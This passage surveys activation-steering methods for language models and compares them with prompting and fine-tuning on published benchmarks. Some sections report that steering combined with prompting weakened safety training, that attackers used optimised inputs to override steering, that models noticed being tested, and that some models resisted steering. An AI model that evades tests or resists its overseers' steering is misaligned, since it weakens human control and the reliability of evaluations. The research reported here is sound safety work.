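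The team also steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Given the start of a story about an old man in a forest, the model drifted into programming terms with plain CAA but continued the story with the scaled version. Given a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the model with scaled steering avoided bananas but wrote about a text file instead. Scaling protects text that needs no steering, but strong steering can still damage the text it is meant to change.

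The classifier works well only if a flat boundary can separate the two kinds of activation. If it does no better than chance, g stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the strength, so the steering is uniform, as in the ordinary method.

AdaSteer also varies the strength, but only for refusals. It takes two readings from each prompt, one along a refusal direction d_r and one along a harmfulness direction d_h. Each reading sets a strength through a straight-line formula:

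λ₁ = w₁ · (reading on d_r) + b₁

λ₂ = w₂ · (reading on d_h) + b₂

The first strength multiplies d_r. The second multiplies the projection of d_h onto d_r, which is s · d_r for some number s. Both changes therefore lie on the same line, and where a layer applies both, the total is (λ₁ + sλ₂)d_r. AdaSteer in effect uses one refusal vector, with a strength that depends on two properties of the prompt.

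AdaSteer adjusts the steering to each prompt, but the operator must first fit those formulas by running sweeps on many other prompts. Canesse and colleagues ran their calibration prompts at a range of strengths and recorded the lowest strength that made the model refuse each one. They then ran a second sweep to find how much of the second change would restore answers to harmless prompts.

### Making the vector vanish on ordinary prompts

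AlphaSteer has no classifier or threshold. It multiplies the residual stream by two matrices that should give zero for an ordinary prompt and the refusal vector for a harmful one:

h ← h + λΔPh

Here λ is the strength. P comes from harmless prompts alone. The operator collects their activations at the last token as the columns of a matrix H_b and decomposes

H_b H_bᵀ = UΛUᵀ

The columns of U are directions at right angles to each other, and the matching entries of Λ show how much the harmless activations use each direction. The operator keeps the least-used directions as the columns of a smaller matrix Û and sets

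P = ÛÛᵀ

Ph is then the part of h that lies along directions where harmless prompts produce little activation. For a prompt like those in H_b, Ph is close to zero, so ΔPh is also close to zero unless Δ is very large.

The operator then fits Δ to harmful prompts, whose activations form the columns of H_m. R contains one copy of the refusal vector r for each of them. Δ is the matrix that minimises

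‖ΔPH_m − R‖² + β‖ΔP‖²

The first term pushes the result for every harmful prompt towards r. The second keeps the matrix small so that it doesn't greatly amplify what remains of a harmless prompt after the projection. The problem has an exact solution, so finding the matrix doesn't require gradient-based training.

Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the third is zero for every harmless prompt in H_b. A harmful prompt has the activation (2, 1, 1). P keeps only the third number, which gives (0, 0, 1), and Δ turns this into r. A harmless prompt at (1, 3, 0) gets no steering. But an unusual harmless prompt at (2, 1, 0.4) gets 0.4r, because H_b contained no similar prompt.

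Even for the prompts in H_b, Ph is rarely exactly zero, because with more prompts than dimensions the activations usually extend at least slightly in every direction. The average squared length of Ph over these prompts is the sum of the kept entries of Λ divided by the number of prompts. Keeping more directions makes harmful prompts easier to recognise but also leaves more of the harmless prompts' activations, so the number of directions is another setting to tune.

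AlphaSteer also requires learning far more parameters than a steering vector does. At a layer with 2,048 numbers per token, Δ has about 4.2 million entries. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues warn that this makes AlphaSteer prone to overfitting when data are scarce. In their toxicity comparison, it did better than plain CAA on the smaller Qwen model and worse on the other two models.

### Changing how the state moves

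*Selective Steering* (2026) rotates the residual stream instead of adding to it. The rotation takes place in a plane defined by two directions at right angles. If x and y are the stream's readings along them, a rotation by an angle φ changes these to

x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

Since x′² + y′² = x² + y², the stream keeps its length, and everything outside the plane stays the same.

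This limits how strongly the operator can steer. Suppose the readings are 3 and 4 and the rest of the stream has length 12, so the total length is 13. Rotation can at most turn the readings into 5 and 0, which raises the cosine with the first direction from 0.23 to 0.38. Adding 10 units along that direction would raise the cosine to 0.72 but lengthen the stream to about 18, and rescaling it to 13 would shrink the rest by more than a quarter. Rotation leaves the rest unchanged but may be too weak when the stream has little length in the plane.

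*Selective Steering* also chooses layers by calculation. It rotates activations only at layers where the average activation with the target behaviour and the average without it have opposite signs along the steering direction. For example, a layer with averages of 3 and −1 qualifies, but one with averages of 5 and 2 doesn't. This rule replaces trial and error over layers, but the operator still has to choose the angle. Keeping the length fixed during rotation may not be the best choice either, since Aparin and Gaintseva got lower perplexity when they made the rotated stream slightly longer.

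*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) limits the change in the output instead. It steers just before the model computes its token scores, with a separate vector for each token, and chooses the vectors to maximise

expected reward − λ · KL(steered ‖ unsteered)

The reward measures the desired behaviour, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the unsteered model. This divergence is hard to optimise over a whole answer because steering also changes the text on which it is measured, so the method uses a simpler local approximation. The operator must supply a reward and choose λ, which sets how much change is acceptable for a given gain in reward. The KL penalty applies to intended changes as well as side effects.

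The most flexible method trains a network to do the steering. In *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), Jin, Deng and colleagues introduce flow-based activation steering (FLAS). Its network reads the current state h, a description c of the concept in words, and a time t, and outputs a velocity v. The state then moves in N steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

The total time T acts as the strength. If the velocity were constant, the steps would add up to Tv, which is ordinary steering with α = T. But the network recalculates the velocity after every step, so the path can bend.

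Suppose the state is a single number h that starts at 0, and the velocity is 4 − h. With T = 1.5 and three steps, the state moves to 2, 3 and then 3.5. Adding the initial velocity as a fixed vector with α = 1.5 would take it to 6. If T and α both double and the flow still takes three steps, the flow ends at 4 and the fixed vector reaches 12. A trained flow may not behave this neatly, but it can learn to slow down where a fixed vector would overshoot.

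Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on about 16,000 concepts from AxBench and tested it on 100 others, with T = 2 throughout. It averaged 1.015 out of 2 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 1.113 on the 9-billion-parameter one. On its training concepts, it scored 1.025 and 1.185, while difference-of-means vectors scored 0.178 and 0.322 even with a strength chosen separately for each concept. This is strong evidence that training can replace tuning for each concept.

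The bending path explains only part of the improvement. With one step instead of three, the score on the smaller model fell from 1.015 to 0.837, still far above the score for difference of means. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a learned step that adapts to the concept and the state.

High strengths did much less damage than usual. The team trained the network with values of T between 0.5 and 2, but at T = 4 the smaller model still had a fluency score of about 0.85. But AxBench does not measure lost knowledge or weakened refusals, so these side effects remain untested.

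FLAS needs a separate network for each base model, with 98 million trained parameters for the smaller Gemma and 255 million for the larger. Because the network runs for every new token, generation takes 1.4 to 1.5 times as long. The team expects better-optimised code to reduce the slowdown.

### Training the model to be steered

An operator who can train the model can try to make it less sensitive to side effects. Cooper Stickland and colleagues proposed an early version in *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024). Their method, KL-then-steer, trains the model to minimise

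average over v of KL(model steered with v ‖ original model)

The training multiplies each vector by a random strength between −c and c, so the model doesn't adapt to just one setting. It also leaves some batches unsteered so that the model keeps its normal abilities. In theory, this training should weaken a vector's effect on every behaviour, including the intended one, but this did not fully happen in the experiments. The method adds a training run with its own settings, and it took some searching to find settings that preserved the unsteered model's performance.

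*STR* (2026) retrains only the feed-forward component at the steering layer. The researchers train the replacement to let steering control the target behaviour, protect other behaviours, and match the original component when there is no steering. They then freeze it and build steering vectors with it in place. They tested vectors for corrigibility, a model's tendency to accept correction, and measured how often the steered models complied with harmful requests. On three safety data sets not used in training, the replacement cut this rate from 42.5% to 14.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 35.0% to 12.9% for a 12-billion-parameter one. However, the training data specifically targeted harmful compliance, so the results don't show that the replacement would prevent a side effect the researchers hadn't thought to include.

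Other researchers build the model differently from the start. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), Mack, Tou and colleagues put a bottleneck before every feed-forward component. The bottleneck describes the residual stream with a small number of active features, chosen from a fixed list, and passes on only what those features represent. The first d features are the individual entries of the stream, where d is the number of entries. Every other feature's direction has entries of 1/√d or −1/√d, and the sign of each depends on whether a certain subset of the bits in the feature's index number contains an even or odd number of ones. A GPU can compute these directions when it needs them instead of storing millions of them.

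The construction guarantees that the overlap between any two features is at most

2/√d + 1/d

With 2,048 dimensions this is about 0.045, only twice the typical overlap of two random directions. Unlike orthogonal steering vectors, this approach also changes how the model detects behaviours, because the feed-forward components can only use the nearly orthogonal features. The bottleneck may also discard small disturbances from steering, because weak features aren't selected. Attention still reads the residual stream directly, so those disturbances can still affect it.

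When the team steered these models, the highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with about 0.18 for a normal model, and fluency fell more slowly as the strength rose. These gains are modest given the cost of training. Mack and colleagues estimate that, at 1.3 billion parameters, their design costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a normal model of similar ability. They built it mainly to make models easier to interpret.

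*Steerable by Design* goes further and gives the model a separate input for steering. The paper divides the pretraining text into segments and labels the concepts in each one using SAE features from an existing model. An encoder processes the labels for the next segment, and the main network uses the encoder's output to predict the text. The model learns to rely on the labels because they describe text it has not yet seen. The paper also swaps the continuations at 15% of segment boundaries, which makes the preceding text a less reliable guide. In normal use, the model predicts its own labels, and an operator steers it by changing them.

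The table compares this method on Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with ordinary difference-of-means steering on Pythia-2.8B, a similar-sized model that the researchers fine-tuned as an assistant. "Quality" is the harmonic mean of fluency and instruction-following. The two methods' strength settings are not comparable.

| Method | Strength setting | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 |
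| | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| | 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| Separate input | 0 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| | 4 | 0.57 | 1.28 |
| | 5 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| | 6 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

As the simple vector's concept score rose from 0.50 to 0.82, its quality score fell from 1.01 to 0.25. With the separate input, the concept score reached 1.31 while quality fell by only 0.14. The concept score was still rising at the highest setting, so the experiment didn't reach the point where this method breaks down.

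The contrast is larger on Pythia than it would be on some other models. On the more heavily trained Qwen2.5-3B, difference of means reached a concept score of 0.94 with a quality of 0.92. Fine-tuning can also produce strong steering without the special pretraining. Pythia fine-tuned on the same steered conversations, with the concept written in the prompt, scored 1.61 for the concept and 1.35 for quality. But the separate input was harder to override. When attackers added optimised input vectors to the prompt to suppress the concept, Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its concept score, while the fine-tuned Pythia kept no more than 42%.

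Building this input requires control over pretraining, which is deeper access than ordinary steering needs. The labelled data took up 2.7 terabytes, and labelling took 5–10% of the computing budget. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for Pythia. The researchers attribute the lower score to repeating the training data nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining.

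But once a provider has built such a model, users may be able to steer it without white-box access. In one version, the user describes the concept in a sentence and a small network turns that sentence into labels. A provider could offer this through a public API without exposing any activations.

### Testing selectivity on harmless prompts

Methods that steer only when needed should not change a model's responses to harmless prompts, even those that resemble the targeted prompts. Canesse and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. They collected 50 successful jailbreaks for each model and used steering to make the model refuse.

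For each failure, another language model wrote ten harmless prompts, called "neighbours". Five kept the structure of the original prompt but asked for something harmless, and five used its key words in a harmless context. The benign-neighbour score is the percentage of these prompts that the steered model doesn't refuse. Each model had 50 failures, so its score covers 500 prompts. A classifier identified the refusals, and it matched the majority of three human raters on 92.6% of a sample of 202 answers.

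The table shows the change in this score, then the change in MMLU accuracy, both in percentage points. "Unconditional" means adding the refusal vector to every prompt.

| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | −31.8 / −20.8 | −36.0 / −21.6 | −49.3 / −6.2 | −70.4 / −17.2 | −46.9 / −16.5 |
| CAST | −16.2 / −3.4 | −7.8 / −1.2 | −26.3 / −0.07 | −22.0 / −0.5 | −18.1 / −1.3 |
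| AdaSteer | −14.2 / −2.5 | −3.2 / −11.9 | −31.8 / −5.8 | −12.1 / −4.0 | −15.3 / −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | −4.4 / −4.9 | −3.4 / −10.3 | −23.3 / −2.5 | −4.0 / −10.2 | −8.8 / −7.0 |

All three selective methods did much less damage than unconditional steering, but which looks best depends on the test. Of the three, CAST had the smallest average loss on MMLU and the largest on harmless neighbours, while AlphaSteer had the reverse. On Llama, CAST's loss was only 0.07 points on MMLU but 26.3 points on harmless neighbours.

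CAST's design explains the gap. When the switch is off, the model behaves exactly as it would without steering, so MMLU mostly measures how often exam questions turn the switch on. Few exam questions look like jailbreaks, but harmless prompts that share a jailbreak's words or structure are much more likely to turn the switch on.

AlphaSteer's larger MMLU losses probably have a different cause. Its steering vanishes only on prompts similar to the harmless ones used to build P, which came from two collections of instructions. An MMLU prompt with five worked multiple-choice examples differs a lot from these, so the projection may remove less of its activation and leave more steering in place. A broader set of harmless prompts might reduce the loss.

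The selective methods also blocked fewer harmful requests on average than unconditional steering. The models refused 30% of harmful test prompts without steering, 73% with CAST, 80% with AlphaSteer, 85% with AdaSteer and 90% with unconditional steering. CAST might have worked better with a strength chosen with its switch in place, but the team used the strength they had chosen for unconditional steering.

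The test was generous in other respects, because the team tuned each method on separate prompts of the same kinds as the test prompts, including harmless ones that resemble jailbreaks. An operator who tunes only on obvious jailbreaks and everyday questions should expect more unnecessary refusals. On Llama, AlphaSteer's mistakes were mostly refusals of harmless prompts with the same structure as a jailbreak, while on Gemma, CAST had more trouble with harmless prompts that shared words with one.

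CAST's average benign-neighbour score also depended on who wrote the neighbours, falling from 80.3% to 73.9% when GPT-4o wrote them. The other methods' averages changed by no more than 2 points.

The ranking didn't hold on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters. It accepted 94.5% of harmless neighbours under unconditional steering, 94.6% under CAST, 84.2% under AdaSteer and 74.8% under AlphaSteer. CAST's switch barely helped on these prompts, and it lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 62.5% to 44.6%.

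## When is steering a better choice than prompting or fine-tuning?

An operator can put the request in the prompt or train the model on examples instead of adding a vector. Wu and colleagues built AxBench in January 2025 to compare steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same 500 concepts, taken from a public list of SAE feature descriptions. For prompting, another language model wrote a short instruction for each concept, which the team placed before the user's request. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on the positive examples of each concept. They scored every method on the same scale from 0 to 2, which combined concept, relevance and fluency.

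The table shows scores for two Gemma 2 models, with steering at layer 20. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weight matrices. LoReFT trains a change to the activations and does not change the weights. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues count it as steering. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for each concept. HyperSteer and FLAS came after AxBench. HyperSteer trains a network that turns a description of a concept into a steering vector, and FLAS is the flow-based method of Jin and colleagues, who compiled the full list.

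| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

Prompting beat every other method in the original comparison, even though steering strength was tuned for each concept and prompting got only one attempt. It also improved the most with the larger model, probably because larger models follow instructions better.

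The SAE result depends partly on the choice of features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours concepts tied to single tokens and that poor labels may have lowered the SAEs' scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label features, and got close to LoRA's score. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself scored well below prompting on the larger model.

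### What later methods changed

HyperSteer scored slightly higher than prompting on concepts from its training data but lower on new ones. FLAS was the first trained method to beat prompting on new concepts, scoring 1.015 against 0.762 on the smaller model and 1.113 against 1.091 on the larger. Its lead on the larger model is only 0.022, which could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for FLAS on the smaller model extends about 0.05 either way.

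*Steer Like the LLM* offers an explanation of why a fixed vector does worse than a prompt. A prompt also changes the activations, and researchers can measure the change by running the same answer through the model with and without the instruction and subtracting. The difference turned out to be large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token. The paper therefore trains a small function to set the strength at each one:

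h ← h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

If w · h + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, 2αv is added at the first and nothing at the second. Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered model imitates the prompted one. The researchers can discard answers in which the prompt failed, so the steered model may outperform the prompted one. The best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of personas.

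But AxBench measures only two kinds of damage, lost relevance and lost fluency. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on a wider set of side effects. On both of their Gemma 2 models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. The table gives some of their results for English prompts on the smaller model, each as a change on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR is the version of the token-by-token method that steers every layer.

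| Method | Rise in concept score | Fall in relevance | Fall in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than a prompt can, but it loses about four times as much relevance. An operator who needs the extra strength may accept that loss. Difference of means is worse than prompting in all three columns.

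The comparison may be unfair to FLAS. Jin and colleagues found that it overtook prompting on new concepts only when they trained it on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, and Yang and colleagues' data set has 500. The overall measure of damage also gives equal weight to eleven different scores, and the ranking of methods changes from one score to another, so an operator who cares only about mathematics might reach a different conclusion.

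Prompting also transferred best to other languages. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English, prompting kept all of its improvement in the combined score, while A-PSR kept 92%, difference of means 46% and FLAS 43%. Most steering methods still produced the concept in the new languages but lost more relevance and fluency.

### Accuracy under Auto Steer

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, the automatic mode of Goodfire's Ember. The researchers asked two Llama models 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had them reason in writing before answering. For each question, they requested 14 styles, such as humorous, concise or misleading, using a prompt, Auto Steer or both. GPT-4o-mini rated behaviour and coherence out of 5.

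| | No request | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.3% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the smaller model and 13.5 on the larger. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance. However, prompting preserved accuracy partly because it changed behaviour so little. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the behaviour score by only 0.02.

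The averages combine two very different groups of styles. Answers to exam questions are already professional and analytical, so steering towards those styles could change little. Humour and emotion were almost absent without steering, and Auto Steer typically raised them to between 4 and 5. Side effects were also worst for these styles. Steering the smaller model towards humour cut accuracy to 32.2% and coherence to 1.4, and steering it towards an "educational" style cut accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. The wrong answers include some responses that had no properly marked answer.

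Sprejer and colleagues expect similar feature-based methods to behave the same way. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than for their conclusion about Auto Steer, because they used the strengths Auto Steer chose. A weaker setting might have preserved more of the accuracy.

### Steering and prompting together

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) varied the steering strength in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. They steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, to control the topic, sentiment, reading level or toxicity of their summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They built each difference-of-means vector from 100 pairs of texts.

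Quality held up at low strengths but fell substantially once α went beyond 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the target, such as good news in a summary steered towards positive sentiment. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Steering for sentiment caused more invention than steering for reading level, presumably because a cheerful summary of a grim article needs new content, while a simpler one needs only simpler words. Invented facts are more dangerous in practice than repetition because readers can miss a false detail in a fluent summary.

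Prompting had a negligible effect on quality but gave weaker control than steering on small models. On Llama 1B, a prompt asking for optimism raised the average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of α = 1 and to 0.79 at α = 2. Both methods worked better on larger models, but prompting improved more, and the two were about equally strong there.

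Combining prompting and steering worked best. With Gemma 12B, a prompt plus steering at α = 0.5 shifted sentiment about as much as steering alone at α = 1.5. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, prediction error at small strengths grows with the square of the strength, so a third of the strength would cause about a ninth of the error. The actual reduction may differ, but a reduction is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that the combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths. Sprejer and colleagues saw less benefit, probably because adding a prompt didn't make Auto Steer choose weaker settings.

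The combination also weakened the models' safety training. At moderate strengths, neither method alone made Llama 3B produce much toxic text, but the two together did, without destroying the quality of the writing.

### Broad targets and exact wording

The choice of method also depends on how precisely the operator specifies the target. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides each target into three levels. For autonomy, the model must express independence at the broadest level, do so by describing self-directed choices at the middle level, and use the word "self-authored" at the narrowest. The table shows the paper's results for personality targets on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The score is again a harmonic mean, here out of 4. RePS is a vector trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

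| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompting | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Steering matched prompting and sometimes beat it at the two broader levels, but difference of means did no better than the unsteered model at controlling exact wording. Results were similar for sentiment and language style and on two other models, although prompting did better more often in those tests.

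A likely reason is that a required word has to appear once, in a suitable place. A fixed vector raises the word's score by a similar amount at every token, so the word either stays too unlikely to appear or becomes likely everywhere. With an instruction in the prompt, the model can use the word in a sentence where it fits. Trained vectors like RePS narrow the gap between steering and prompting, but prompting is still the better choice for an operator who needs a particular phrase.

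### Adding a concept and removing one

Most of these tests involve adding something to a model's output, but Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues also tested removal in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026). They used four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a pretrained-only version and a version trained to follow instructions. They tried to add 60 concepts, such as carrots or the colour red, to answers to general requests like "Tell a story". Separately, they tried to remove toxicity from answers to prompts designed to provoke it.

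Prompting and fine-tuning were better at adding concepts, while all three steering methods were better at removing toxicity. A user's provocation can weaken a prompt's instruction to stay polite, but a steering vector is applied whatever the user writes. The toxicity result covers only one kind of removal and fairly simple prompts, and Macocco and colleagues accept that more elaborate prompts might do better.

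They also report that steering had little success adding concepts to the output of the instruction-tuned models, which mostly wrote what they would have written without it. It worked on the pretrained versions but made their text much less fluent.

The finding suggests that settings which work on a pretrained model may do nothing after instruction tuning, but it probably doesn't mean that instruction-tuned models resist steering in general. If the strength were too low, an operator would also see fluent answers that hardly change, and Macocco and colleagues recommend searching for better settings where a method has adjustable ones. All the models in AxBench and in Xu and colleagues' tests were instruction-tuned too, and difference of means clearly changed their behaviour on broad targets.

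The same experiments cast doubt on perplexity as a check for damage. Across all combinations of model and method, the perplexity of the answers, as measured by a separate model, did not correlate with fluency. When a steered model repeats "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", the text is very predictable, so it gets a good perplexity score. The share of distinct words in the text, which takes almost no computation to measure, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

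### Steering compared with fine-tuning

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that fewer studies compare steering with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning clearly beat simple steering vectors on AxBench, but those results don't show which method works better with little data.

*Don't Lose Focus* compares its own steering method with LoRA on TruthfulQA, using small sets of examples and Llama 3.1 8B. LoRA improved truthfulness much less and reduced general ability more, and this reduction grew with the number of examples. The comparison covers only one task and one model, and the paper doesn't present it as a full one. Yang and colleagues found that LoRA needed more examples than difference of means, which reached much of its full effect with a few, though that effect was small. Trained steering methods such as FLAS and A-PSR also needed more data, so they keep less of steering's advantage over fine-tuning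 when examples are few.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Fixed vector | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text only | Weights, or a provider's training service | Activations, on every forward pass | Activations, on every forward pass |
| Preparation | Writing and testing a prompt | Examples and a training run | A few examples, then a search over layers and strengths | Many examples and a training run |
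| Precision | Good, including exact wording | Depends on the examples | Good for broad targets, poor for exact wording | Better, but still weaker on exact wording |
| Damage to output | Usually slight | Varies with the data | Rises quickly with strength | Lower for the same effect, but above prompting |

For most operators who want a style or topic, it makes sense to try a prompt first and add moderate steering if the prompt is too weak. Fine-tuning is a better choice when they have plenty of examples and want the change to be permanent.

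### Where steering does better

Prompting doesn't outperform steering in every direct comparison. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) had models write a question about a debate topic and steered the models towards one of seven question types, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. The method combines SAE features to move the model's pattern of active features towards the pattern found in thousands of example questions of the desired type.

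Steering worked better than prompting for five of the seven question types, on both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The largest gap on Gemma was for questions about the scope of a claim, where steering produced the right type 92.5% of the time and prompting 25.5%. Prompting worked better for questions about criteria, at 97.5% against 80% for steering.

The comparison gives steering an advantage, because Morise reports the best of many strengths and settings for each type but only one prompt. A gap of 67 points is too large to be luck with 200 topics per type, though a clearer prompt might close much of it. Each vector also required at least 10,000 example questions, which is far more work than rewriting an instruction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* also found that the better method depended on the task. Prompting did better on AxBench, but the paper's own method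 led on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models.

Researchers can also use steering, but not prompting, to test whether a direction inside the model causes a behaviour. For example, a direction that is active whenever a model flatters its user might produce the flattery or only accompany it. To find out, a researcher can keep the prompt fixed, change the activations along that direction, and compare the result with that of a random change of the same length. Changing the prompt instead would alter thousands of directions at once, so the researcher couldn't tell whether this one was responsible.

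AxBench shows why this test is necessary. Wu and colleagues' linear probes scored 0.94 at detecting concepts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but steering with the same directions scored only 0.098 out of 2. A direction that detects a concept very well can still be poor at producing it. Jørgensen and Hansen had better results with their SAE features, which were "surprisingly causal" of the labels they had assigned. A successful test shows that steering along a direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces it that way.

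Steering is also useful for evaluators who want to see how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. A prompt saying that it isn't being tested may make the model more likely to treat the situation as a test. A steering vector can suppress the model's internal representation of being tested without adding any text to the prompt.

### Will steering stop working on stronger models?

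*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 essay, predicts that single-vector steering will fail on more capable models and warns against relying on it for such tests. It argues that steering works only within a range of strengths, because the model recovers from weaker steering and loses its abilities under stronger steering. If models get better at noticing and correcting odd text, including their own, the lower limit of this range will rise, and no strength will work if it reaches the upper limit.

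The essay gives two reasons to expect models to resist steering soon. Models can already detect steering to a small extent, and developers can train them to detect it better. Resistance might also grow as fast as models' awareness of being tested, which first showed in Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and had become a serious obstacle for outside evaluators by early 2026.

The author also ran a small test on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. The models had to say what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon), while a vector built from the words "owl" and "hawk" pushed them towards "owl". At some strengths, the smaller models gave the wrong answer but could still solve simple coding problems. The larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl". On two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, the range of workable strengths also narrowed as size increased.

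This is weak evidence for the general claim because each vector came from a single pair of words and the coding test had only five questions. The author also suspects that a specific false fact is an especially hard target for steering, since larger models may store facts more redundantly across their layers. If so, the test provides little evidence about steering a model's tone or its vaguer sense of being tested.

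McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, give better evidence that models can recover from steering. They used SAE features to push models off topic and found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering was still on. It did so in 3.8% of cases, and smaller Llama and Gemma models did so less often. Prompts and fine-tuning could make this behaviour more common. The rate is low, but it includes only explicit corrections, not cases where a model ignored the steering without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues note that such resistance could protect a model against tampering but could also block steering meant to make it safer.

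Studies disagree on whether steering becomes less effective as models grow. Macocco and colleagues found that it did, but Braun and colleagues found that, for summaries, larger models responded more to steering and kept their quality at strengths that damaged smaller ones. Auto Steer raised the behaviour score by about half a point on both Llama models, and the larger one lost less accuracy. Difference of means also scored higher on the larger Gemma model in AxBench. So the range of usable strengths doesn't shrink with size in every setting, at least up to 70 billion parameters. But studies repeatedly find that prompting improves faster with size, which weakens the case for steering large models even where it still works.

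One commenter on the essay objected that steering methods could improve along with the models. The author replied that safety plans would then depend on finding a better method for each new generation. Another commenter tested a different technique on Gemma models of up to 12 billion parameters and reported no clear decline with size. The essay also concedes that more advanced methods, such as removing SAE features, seem to work on the strongest Claude models of the time. Testing the prediction properly would require measuring the usable range on frontier models, and only the developers of closed models can do this for those models.
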